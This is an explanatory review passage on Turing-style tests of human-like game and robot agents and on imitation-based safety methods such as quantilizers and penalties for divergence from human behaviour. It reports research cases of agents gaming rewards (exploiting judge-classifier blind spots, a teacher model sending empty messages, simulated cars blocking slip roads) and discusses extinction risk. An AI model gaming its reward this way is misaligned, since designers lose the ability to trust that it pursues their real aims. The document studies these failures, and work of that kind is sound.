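In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The BotPrize, a contest that Hingston described in 2009, applied the idea to programs playing the shooting game Unreal Tournament. Researchers have since adapted the test to other games, including Street Fighter, according to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025).

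In some tests, people judged the other players while playing the game. Milani and colleagues report that judging then became part of the game. Some players concentrated on playing and others on judging, which made the verdicts unreliable. Many researchers therefore show judges recordings instead, although the judges then can't step into the agent's path to see how it reacts.

The Navigation Turing Test uses recordings of a character crossing a large game map. Devlin and colleagues ran two studies with 30 judges each, all recruited from the researchers' own institution. Every judge saw ten pairs of clips, six matching a person against an agent and four matching two different agents. For each pair, the judge answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?"

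The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Judges picked the person in 77% of pairs with the symbolic agent and 84% of pairs with the hybrid agent, so the hybrid agent was slightly easier to tell from a person. But when the two agents appeared together, judges usually thought the hybrid one was more human.

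How strongly the judges preferred the hybrid agent depended on what else they had seen. Those who had been comparing the hybrid agent with people chose it over the symbolic agent 78% of the time, while those who had been comparing the symbolic agent with people chose the hybrid 62% of the time. A designer who wants to know which of two agents is more human-like should therefore have the same judges compare them directly.

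Devlin and colleagues also trained six classifiers as an automated substitute for human judges. The classifiers learned to separate human recordings from agent recordings, using 100 human recordings from four players. Each took as input the character's position, the video, or a single image summarising one of these. On new clips, including some from three other players, the classifiers identified the source correctly between 58% and 85% of the time.

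Most judges had been right about every pair containing a person, so a classifier that identified people correctly also agreed with the judges. But all six classifiers agreed poorly with the judges on pairs of agents. The two best classifiers used only the character's position, so they probably relied on different evidence from the judges, who watched the video.

### The agent that passed

Milani and colleagues repeated the test with both agents and added a third, which had extra penalties and finer steering. They recruited judges through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and removed low-quality answers. Each agent had its own group of judges, and everyone in a group saw the same six pairs of clips, each with one clip of a person and one of that agent.

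A judge's accuracy is the share of the six pairs in which they picked the person's clip. The researchers calculated a 95% interval for the median accuracy by drawing 10,000 random samples from the judges' results. An agent passed if the interval included 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | Fail |
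| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | Fail |
| With penalties and finer steering | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Pass |

Judges also explained their choices. Two researchers sorted 395 of these explanations from the studies of the hybrid agent and the new agent. Judges most often cited how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a purpose. They also mentioned avoiding collisions, compared the character with their own play, or said one clip just felt more natural.

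Judges gave similar reasons for both agents. Looking for the jerkier character helps judges spot an agent that jerks, but not one trained to move smoothly. Judges with at least five correct answers tended to describe the human-like character as smooth. Less accurate judges more often gave smoothness as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected a machine to move perfectly.

Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as unsure about the symbolic agent, which they usually identified as a machine, as about the new agent, which they usually did not. The symbolic agent's clips averaged only 8.3 seconds, compared with 15.3 for the hybrid agent's, which may explain why judges were unsure about it. Experience with video games made no clear difference to accuracy.

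Milani and colleagues asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", a different question from the one in the earlier test. They wanted characters that move convincingly, not ones that trick players into thinking a person is in control.

This wording makes the accuracy scores harder to interpret, because the human clips showed people playing a game. One judge rejected a clip because the character's jump would have badly hurt a real person. If a human player had made that jump, the judge would have answered the question sensibly and still been marked wrong. Such answers lower accuracy and so help an agent pass. They can't explain the whole result, because the two older agents failed with the same question.

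Milani and colleagues suspect that asking about gaming experience first also encouraged judges to think about players. They suggest asking both questions in future, so that judges notice how the two differ.

### Does guessing show there is no difference?

An agent passes this test if the judges' choices don't show a difference, but there may still be one. With few comparisons, the confidence interval is wide and an agent can pass easily. In the robot-hand study by Luqman and colleagues, judges comparing the best agent with a person picked the person 57% of the time. If that agent appeared in about 53 comparisons, the 95% interval would be 44% to 70%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the agent would pass. With 552 comparisons and the same 57%, the interval would be 53% to 61% and the agent would fail.

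Milani and colleagues had more judges for the new agent than for the others, so they repeated the calculation with random groups of 50 judges. All 100 intervals included 0.5. This is weak support for the result, because smaller groups give wider intervals, which are more likely to include 0.5.

The median also hides small differences. With six pairs, a judge can score only 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on. If every judge has a 57% chance of picking the person in each pair, about 52% of judges get three or fewer right, so the median is still three out of six. The same holds for any accuracy between about 42% and 58%, so an agent caught 57% of the time would usually pass however many judges took part. The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 in the table is therefore less precise than it looks.

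An equivalence test requires the designer to show that judges' accuracy is close to chance. Before the test, the designer chooses the largest difference from chance that would not matter, such as 0.05. The agent then passes only if the results show that accuracy lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

With 92 judges and six pairs each, there are 552 judgements. If they are independent, the standard error of the average accuracy near 0.5 is

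√(0.5 × 0.5 / 552) = 0.021

An equivalence test at the usual 5% level requires the whole 90% interval to fall inside the chosen range. That interval extends 1.645 × 0.021 = 0.035 on each side of the observed accuracy, which must therefore lie within 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015 of 0.5. This means the judges must get between 268 and 284 answers right.

Here, having fewer judges makes passing harder. With 50 judges and 300 judgements, the agent would pass only if exactly 150 answers were right. Even with 552 judgements, an agent that nobody can distinguish from a person would pass only about half the time. The designer would need about 860 judgements to give it an 80% chance of passing.

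These figures are optimistic, because six answers from one judge are not independent. A judge who thinks smooth movement is a sign of a machine may make the same mistake several times. If the correlation between answers from the same judge is 0.1, the 552 judgements give only about as much information as 370 independent ones.

Showing every judge the same six pairs is a more serious weakness. Only some clips contain a giveaway, so accuracy varies from pair to pair. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the choice of six pairs alone adds a standard error of 0.1/√6 = 0.041. The 90% interval then extends at least 0.067 on each side, so the agent couldn't pass even with an observed accuracy of exactly 0.5. Using more pairs would reduce this error, which adding judges would not do. Each judge could still watch only six, drawn from a much larger set.

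The study by Milani and colleagues is good evidence that the new agent was much harder to identify as a machine than the two older ones, but it does not establish that people can't tell it from a human player.

An equivalence test doesn't protect against careless judges either, since random answers also average 0.5. The older agents are a useful check, because judges recruited in the same way usually identified them as machines.

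Pass-or-fail tests also give little information about agents that are far from human. *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) describes a graded alternative from research on robot handshakes. The participant holds a stylus driven by a mixture of forces from a person and from a model of human movement. By varying the mixture and recording people's answers, researchers can grade each model's human-likeness.

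### Judge tests in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 robot-hand study by Guo and colleagues, how well judges could tell human from machine depended heavily on the task. They had the most trouble when the hand was turning a pen. An agent trained only by trial and error opened a door in 43% of attempts but fooled almost none of the judges on that task. The best agents in this study and in the one by Luqman and colleagues had trained on demonstrations.

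The largest recent study, *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots. The researchers transferred the movement in every clip to the same plain computer-drawn body to hide the robots' metal shells and exposed joints. Thirty people rated each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human), which took more than 500 hours. The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest.

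The table gives average ratings for some of the 15 actions, using only real robots and not simulated ones.

| Action | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 |

Robots came closer to people in walking and dancing than in fast movements such as jumping. People scored well below 5, so their scores are the baseline for judging the robots. In a separate test, a newer robot, XPeng's IRON, averaged 4.36, higher than the human average for walking.

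Simulated robots scored higher than real ones, probably because their movements were recorded from people and adapted to a robot's body. The software used to convert the robots to plain figures was designed for human bodies, so it may also have affected the scores by making some robots look more or less natural than they were.

Li and colleagues also asked people to imitate robots. These people's scores partly overlapped with the robots', and in some matched dance clips the two scores were nearly identical. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that a machine produced the movement.

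*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test in which a judge interacts with a robot for one minute without words, then decides whether a person was controlling it remotely. The robot looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it, so the judge can't rely on its appearance, but can test its reactions. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes a similar test with a robot that also talks, moves around and collects packages.

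In *ViT-H* (2026), 20 volunteers with a background in computer vision or robotics watched a person's movement and chose which of two robot clips reproduced it better. This measures how well a robot copies a particular movement, but only relative to the other robot, so the preferred one may still copy it poorly.

None of these recent tests isolates the effect of a reward written without demonstrations. The study by Milani and colleagues still provides the most direct evidence from judges about such a reward, although it also changed the steering.

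### When the judge becomes the reward

If judges can recognise human-like behaviour, their verdicts can serve as the agent's reward. But the agent then learns whatever convinces the judges, including behaviour that succeeds only because they misread or miss something. Judges who take bumping into a wall as a sign of a distracted human player would teach the agent to bump into walls. They would also miss behaviour that repeats over longer periods if they saw only short clips.

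Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so a classifier usually replaces them, but it has blind spots of its own. The best classifiers in the Navigation Turing Test used only the character's position, so an agent rewarded by one could swing its camera wildly without losing reward, as long as its path looked normal. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

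The classifiers' poor agreement on pairs of agents is another problem, because during training the reward has to show which of two versions of an agent is more human-like. Even a classifier that separates people from today's agents very well may give no useful guidance for training the next one.

Li and colleagues trained a network to predict their raters' scores and suggest using it as a reward for humanoid robots. Its predictions were off by 0.58 points on average, and its ranking of the clips had a correlation of 0.68 with the raters' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google that can interpret video, reached a correlation of at most 0.23, although newer models may do better.

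The network discards the body's position in the room and the direction it faces before scoring a clip, so it probably can't detect feet that slide along the floor or a body that spins on the spot. A designer who used the network as a reward would need separate penalties for both.

Such classifiers also require human recordings. Devlin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both needed recordings of people doing the task. An agent rewarded by such a classifier therefore learns from demonstrations indirectly, as in adversarial imitation, where the classifier keeps training alongside the agent. Updating the classifier makes it harder for the agent to exploit a fixed blind spot, but requires comparing each new version of the agent with human recordings.

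*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes language models trained to imitate people's messages, with a reward based on a Turing test, and evaluates them with both human and machine judges. Human judges found the trained model's Reddit posts more human-like than those of the model it started from, but showed no significant preference for them over posts from a model trained with another reward, Sim-RL.

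The human results favoured the method less clearly than the results from a language model acting as judge. People may be the less reliable judges, a possibility raised in the paper, since the language model identified the real messages at least as accurately in most conditions. Training may also have produced text that appeals more to a language model than to people. These explanations have opposite implications for a designer, and agreement on ordinary messages can't show which is right, because training may produce messages unlike any the judge has seen.

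A designer who trains against a judge should therefore test the agent with people who had no part in the reward. These people should watch longer clips than those used in training and, where possible, interact with the agent.

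## Human-likeness as a route to safety

Some researchers hope that making an agent act like people will make it safer. An agent that maximises a flawed reward can find harmful actions that its designer never thought to penalise. Many of these are actions no person would take, so keeping the agent close to human behaviour would rule them out without anyone listing them. Two methods derive a mathematical bound on harm from this idea, but both need a model of what people do.

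### Choosing among the better human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Take a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would take each action.
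2. Rank the actions by the written reward, and keep the best ones until they account for a fraction q of human behaviour.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution means dividing the remaining probabilities by q. The agent's probability Q(a) of taking an action a is therefore at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, the agent's expected harm is

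Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base)

Suppose harm is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and one human action in a thousand causes an accident. With q = 0.01, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if every harmful action is in the top 1%, in which case a tenth of the actions in that group are harmful. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

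A designer with a model of human behaviour can approximate this agent by drawing 100 actions from the model and choosing the one with the highest reward. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability is at most 100 times the human probability, and the same bound holds.

The bound applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it is among people. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Treating the whole episode as one choice restores the bound, and *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a related rule for multi-step problems.

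The bound also assumes that the effects missing from the written reward can only be harmful. If some are beneficial, the average harm from people's actions could be low because common benefits offset rare disasters, and the agent might cause the disasters without the benefits. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the bound to hidden benefits of up to b per action, which adds b(1 − q)/q to the possible loss. With q = 0.01 and b = 1, this adds 99, which makes the bound useless.

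Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simple games and control tasks. In one, the written reward was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and an agent that maximised it leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer trained on the best 1% of 3,835 human attempts did much better than an agent that imitated all of them, as measured by the true score, which counted distance and time. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. The quantilizers may have had too little data to learn from, since the best tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38.

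### Penalising departures from human behaviour

The other method lets the agent maximise its reward but subtracts a penalty for acting differently from people. If h(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, the agent's policy π maximises

Σ π(a)R(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/h(a)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent's choices from people's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to the human policy times exp(reward/β):

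π(a) = h(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Σ_b h(b) exp(R(b)/β)

This is the softmax rule again, except that it starts from human probabilities instead of treating every action alike.

Suppose people heading for a door walk 99.9% of the time and hurl themselves at it 0.1% of the time, and the written reward is 2 higher for hurling than for walking. At β = 1, the agent multiplies the odds of hurling by e² = 7.4, so it hurls itself 0.7% of the time. At β = 0.2, it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and hurls itself 96% of the time. If people never hurled themselves at the door, the agent wouldn't either, at any β.

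This policy also limits harm. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by Δ, no action is more than exp(Δ/β) times as likely under the policy as it is among people. In the example, expected harm is at most 7.4 times the human level at β = 1. At β = 0.2, the factor is 22,000, so the bound is useful only if people almost never do harm.

### Why a written reward gives no such bound

Both bounds compare the agent with the probabilities of human actions, which normally come from demonstrations. An agent trained only on a written reward has no substitute for them. Carey proved that good demonstrations guarantee nothing about an agent that sometimes takes actions people never take, because those actions could do any amount of harm.

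An agent with a well-written reward behaves like a person because that behaviour earns the most reward in the situations it trained on. In a new situation, it does whatever it predicts from its training will earn the most, whether or not a person would do the same. Schumacher and colleagues' walking agents are rewarded for speed and penalised for effort and for pain in their own bodies. On an empty floor, this produces a fairly human walk. In a crowd, the reward would discourage an agent from walking into people only if the collision slowed it down or hurt it.

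Testing under changed conditions lets the designer check the match with human behaviour in more situations. If 3,000 randomly chosen trials produce no accident, the designer can be 95% confident that the accident rate in such trials is below about 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound applies only to places and tasks like those in the trials.

Without demonstrations, designers can still make an agent somewhat safer by limiting its body. An agent whose simulated muscles are no stronger than a person's can't push harder than a person, whatever its reward. However, the safety argument concerns things people are able to do but usually don't, such as pushing a stranger over, and physical limits don't prevent these.

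A designer could also build the base distribution without recording people doing the task. Taylor's bound holds for any base whose harm is known to be low, including an agent with varied behaviour trained on a written reward. If that agent's accident rate is below 0.1% in testing, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses among its behaviours will have a rate below 1% in the same conditions. The designer could instead use an existing formula for human behaviour, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) did when it used a standard model of human driving as the base in a traffic simulation. With either kind of base, looking human is not enough for safety, and its harm must also be low.

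### When the model of people is imperfect

A bound on an agent's divergence from a model of people is useful only if the model is accurate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the model won't be accurate in new situations. When the recordings don't cover a situation, a careful imitator is uncertain what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent that takes such an action as often as the imitator predicts gets no penalty, even though its divergence from the real person is infinite.

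They prove a stronger result for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The two programs fit all data recorded before the event equally well. If the longer program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. After the event, the agent can follow the longer program indefinitely, and its total divergence from the predictor will be at most about ln(2²⁰) ≈ 13.9.

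More recordings hardly help, because the agent needs only one simple event that has never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues show that such events run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

In one experiment, a language model was trained to play a teacher and rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, without this training, served as both the student and the base policy. The agent's divergence from the base policy was limited to a fixed total per conversation. A limit of 10 lets the agent always show a behaviour that the base model produces in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations.

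With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, and staying silent afterwards added little. With a budget of 10, the agent did this only some of the time. Another language model judged the base model's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the budget-10 agent's in 85%.

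Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent probably differed more from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can switch to a simple, inhuman habit with little penalty, but it doesn't show that nearly optimal behaviour is usually simple.

One proposed solution is an imitator that keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it, so a penalty for diverging from this imitator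 is at least as strict as one for diverging from the person. Requests for help become rare over time, but a person has to be available to answer them, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced agent trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so an agent that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation. The risk comes from combining an imitator with a maximiser, which looks for whichever of the imitator's strangest predictions earn the most reward. Sampling from the imitator alone rarely produces those predictions.

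*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* objects to pure imitation on the grounds that human decisions involve planning, so a good imitator would have to learn a planning process, which might pursue a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside the imitator is useful only for predicting what a person would do. People plan somewhat lazily, so a planner that would do anything to reach its goal would predict them badly. This reply doesn't cover an agent with a written reward, because its training selects for reward, not for resemblance to people.

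### Which differences to penalise

The penalty above compares the agent's actions with people's one step at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues object that small differences in action can lead to large differences in outcome. In their simulation of diabetes care, an agent usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. They prefer to compare how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there.

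They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour more heavily. Suppose people do something 0.1% of the time. If the agent goes from doing it 1% of the time to 10%, the KL divergence rises by a factor of 26, from 0.014 to 0.37, and the chi-squared divergence rises by a factor of 121, from 0.08 to 9.8.

This choice comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the written reward and what the designer really wants, measured over the base policy's behaviour. If the agent improves on the base by g standard deviations of the written reward, and its chi-squared divergence from the base is χ², its true improvement is at least

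(1/r)[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, that is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the agent may be worse than the base.

The table shows the true reward in three of their simulations, where values closer to zero are better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Diabetes | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
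| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars drove among human drivers and were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, they blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. Either penalty prevented this, and the choice between them mattered most in the diabetes task. The comparison makes every kind of penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers reported results for the weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

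The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* reverses the version in the previous sections, using Σ h(a) ln[h(a)/π(a)]. This penalises an agent for neglecting what people do, which can make it more human-like, but it doesn't forbid inhuman actions. If 10% of the time an agent takes an action that people never take, and otherwise chooses as people do, its penalty is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, whereas the earlier version would give an infinite penalty.

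### When the agent can't do what people do

Staying close to human behaviour can also lead an agent to behave badly if its abilities differ from people's. Paul Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over exactly as a person does, so it may match human behaviour more closely by knocking them over.

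The most faithful imitation is to knock the blocks over every time. That matches the person in 5% of attempts and has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05) = 3.0. Stacking the blocks slowly never matches, so its divergence is infinite. A quantilizer has the same problem, because slow stacking has zero probability in the base distribution.

Comparing only outcomes would solve the block-stacking case, since the blocks end up stacked whether the robot works slowly or quickly. But somebody then has to decide which differences matter, and an agent may do harm through a difference that the comparison ignores. Christiano thinks the sensible response is to return to maximisation, for example by having people rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour, though he acknowledges that maximisation has its own problems. A written reward suits this example because it can be given for any finished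 stack, but it lacks the protection that made imitation attractive.

### Human-like behaviour and human-like aims

An agent can behave as people do in every situation tested and still have aims that no person has, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Its aims are human-like if its reward ranks outcomes as a person would, including outcomes that have never occurred.

A written reward can include some human aims. The penalties that make a simulated body walk naturally partly match what people want, which is to save effort and avoid pain. But leaving out other aims is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, when resources are limited, maximising a reward based on some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. Human-like movement may also hide what the reward leaves out. A pedestrian who sees a robot walk like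 a person may expect it to stop for a child as a person would.

Human-like aims don't always lead to human-like behaviour. A self-driving car built to avoid accidents, as its passengers want, might brake a hundredth of a second after a child stepped into the road, faster than any human driver could. A penalty for departing from human behaviour would discourage such fast braking. If the penalty were based on recorded traffic, it would also push the car towards the habits of distracted drivers.

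People also do harm, and a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. No recording shows what most people would do with far more power than they have now. Even in ordinary circumstances, a human rate of harm may be too high for a machine that acts much more often. A person who makes 100 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, causes such harm about once every 27 years. An agent that makes ten million decisions a day with the same risk per decision causes it about ten times a day, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it up to a thousand times a day.
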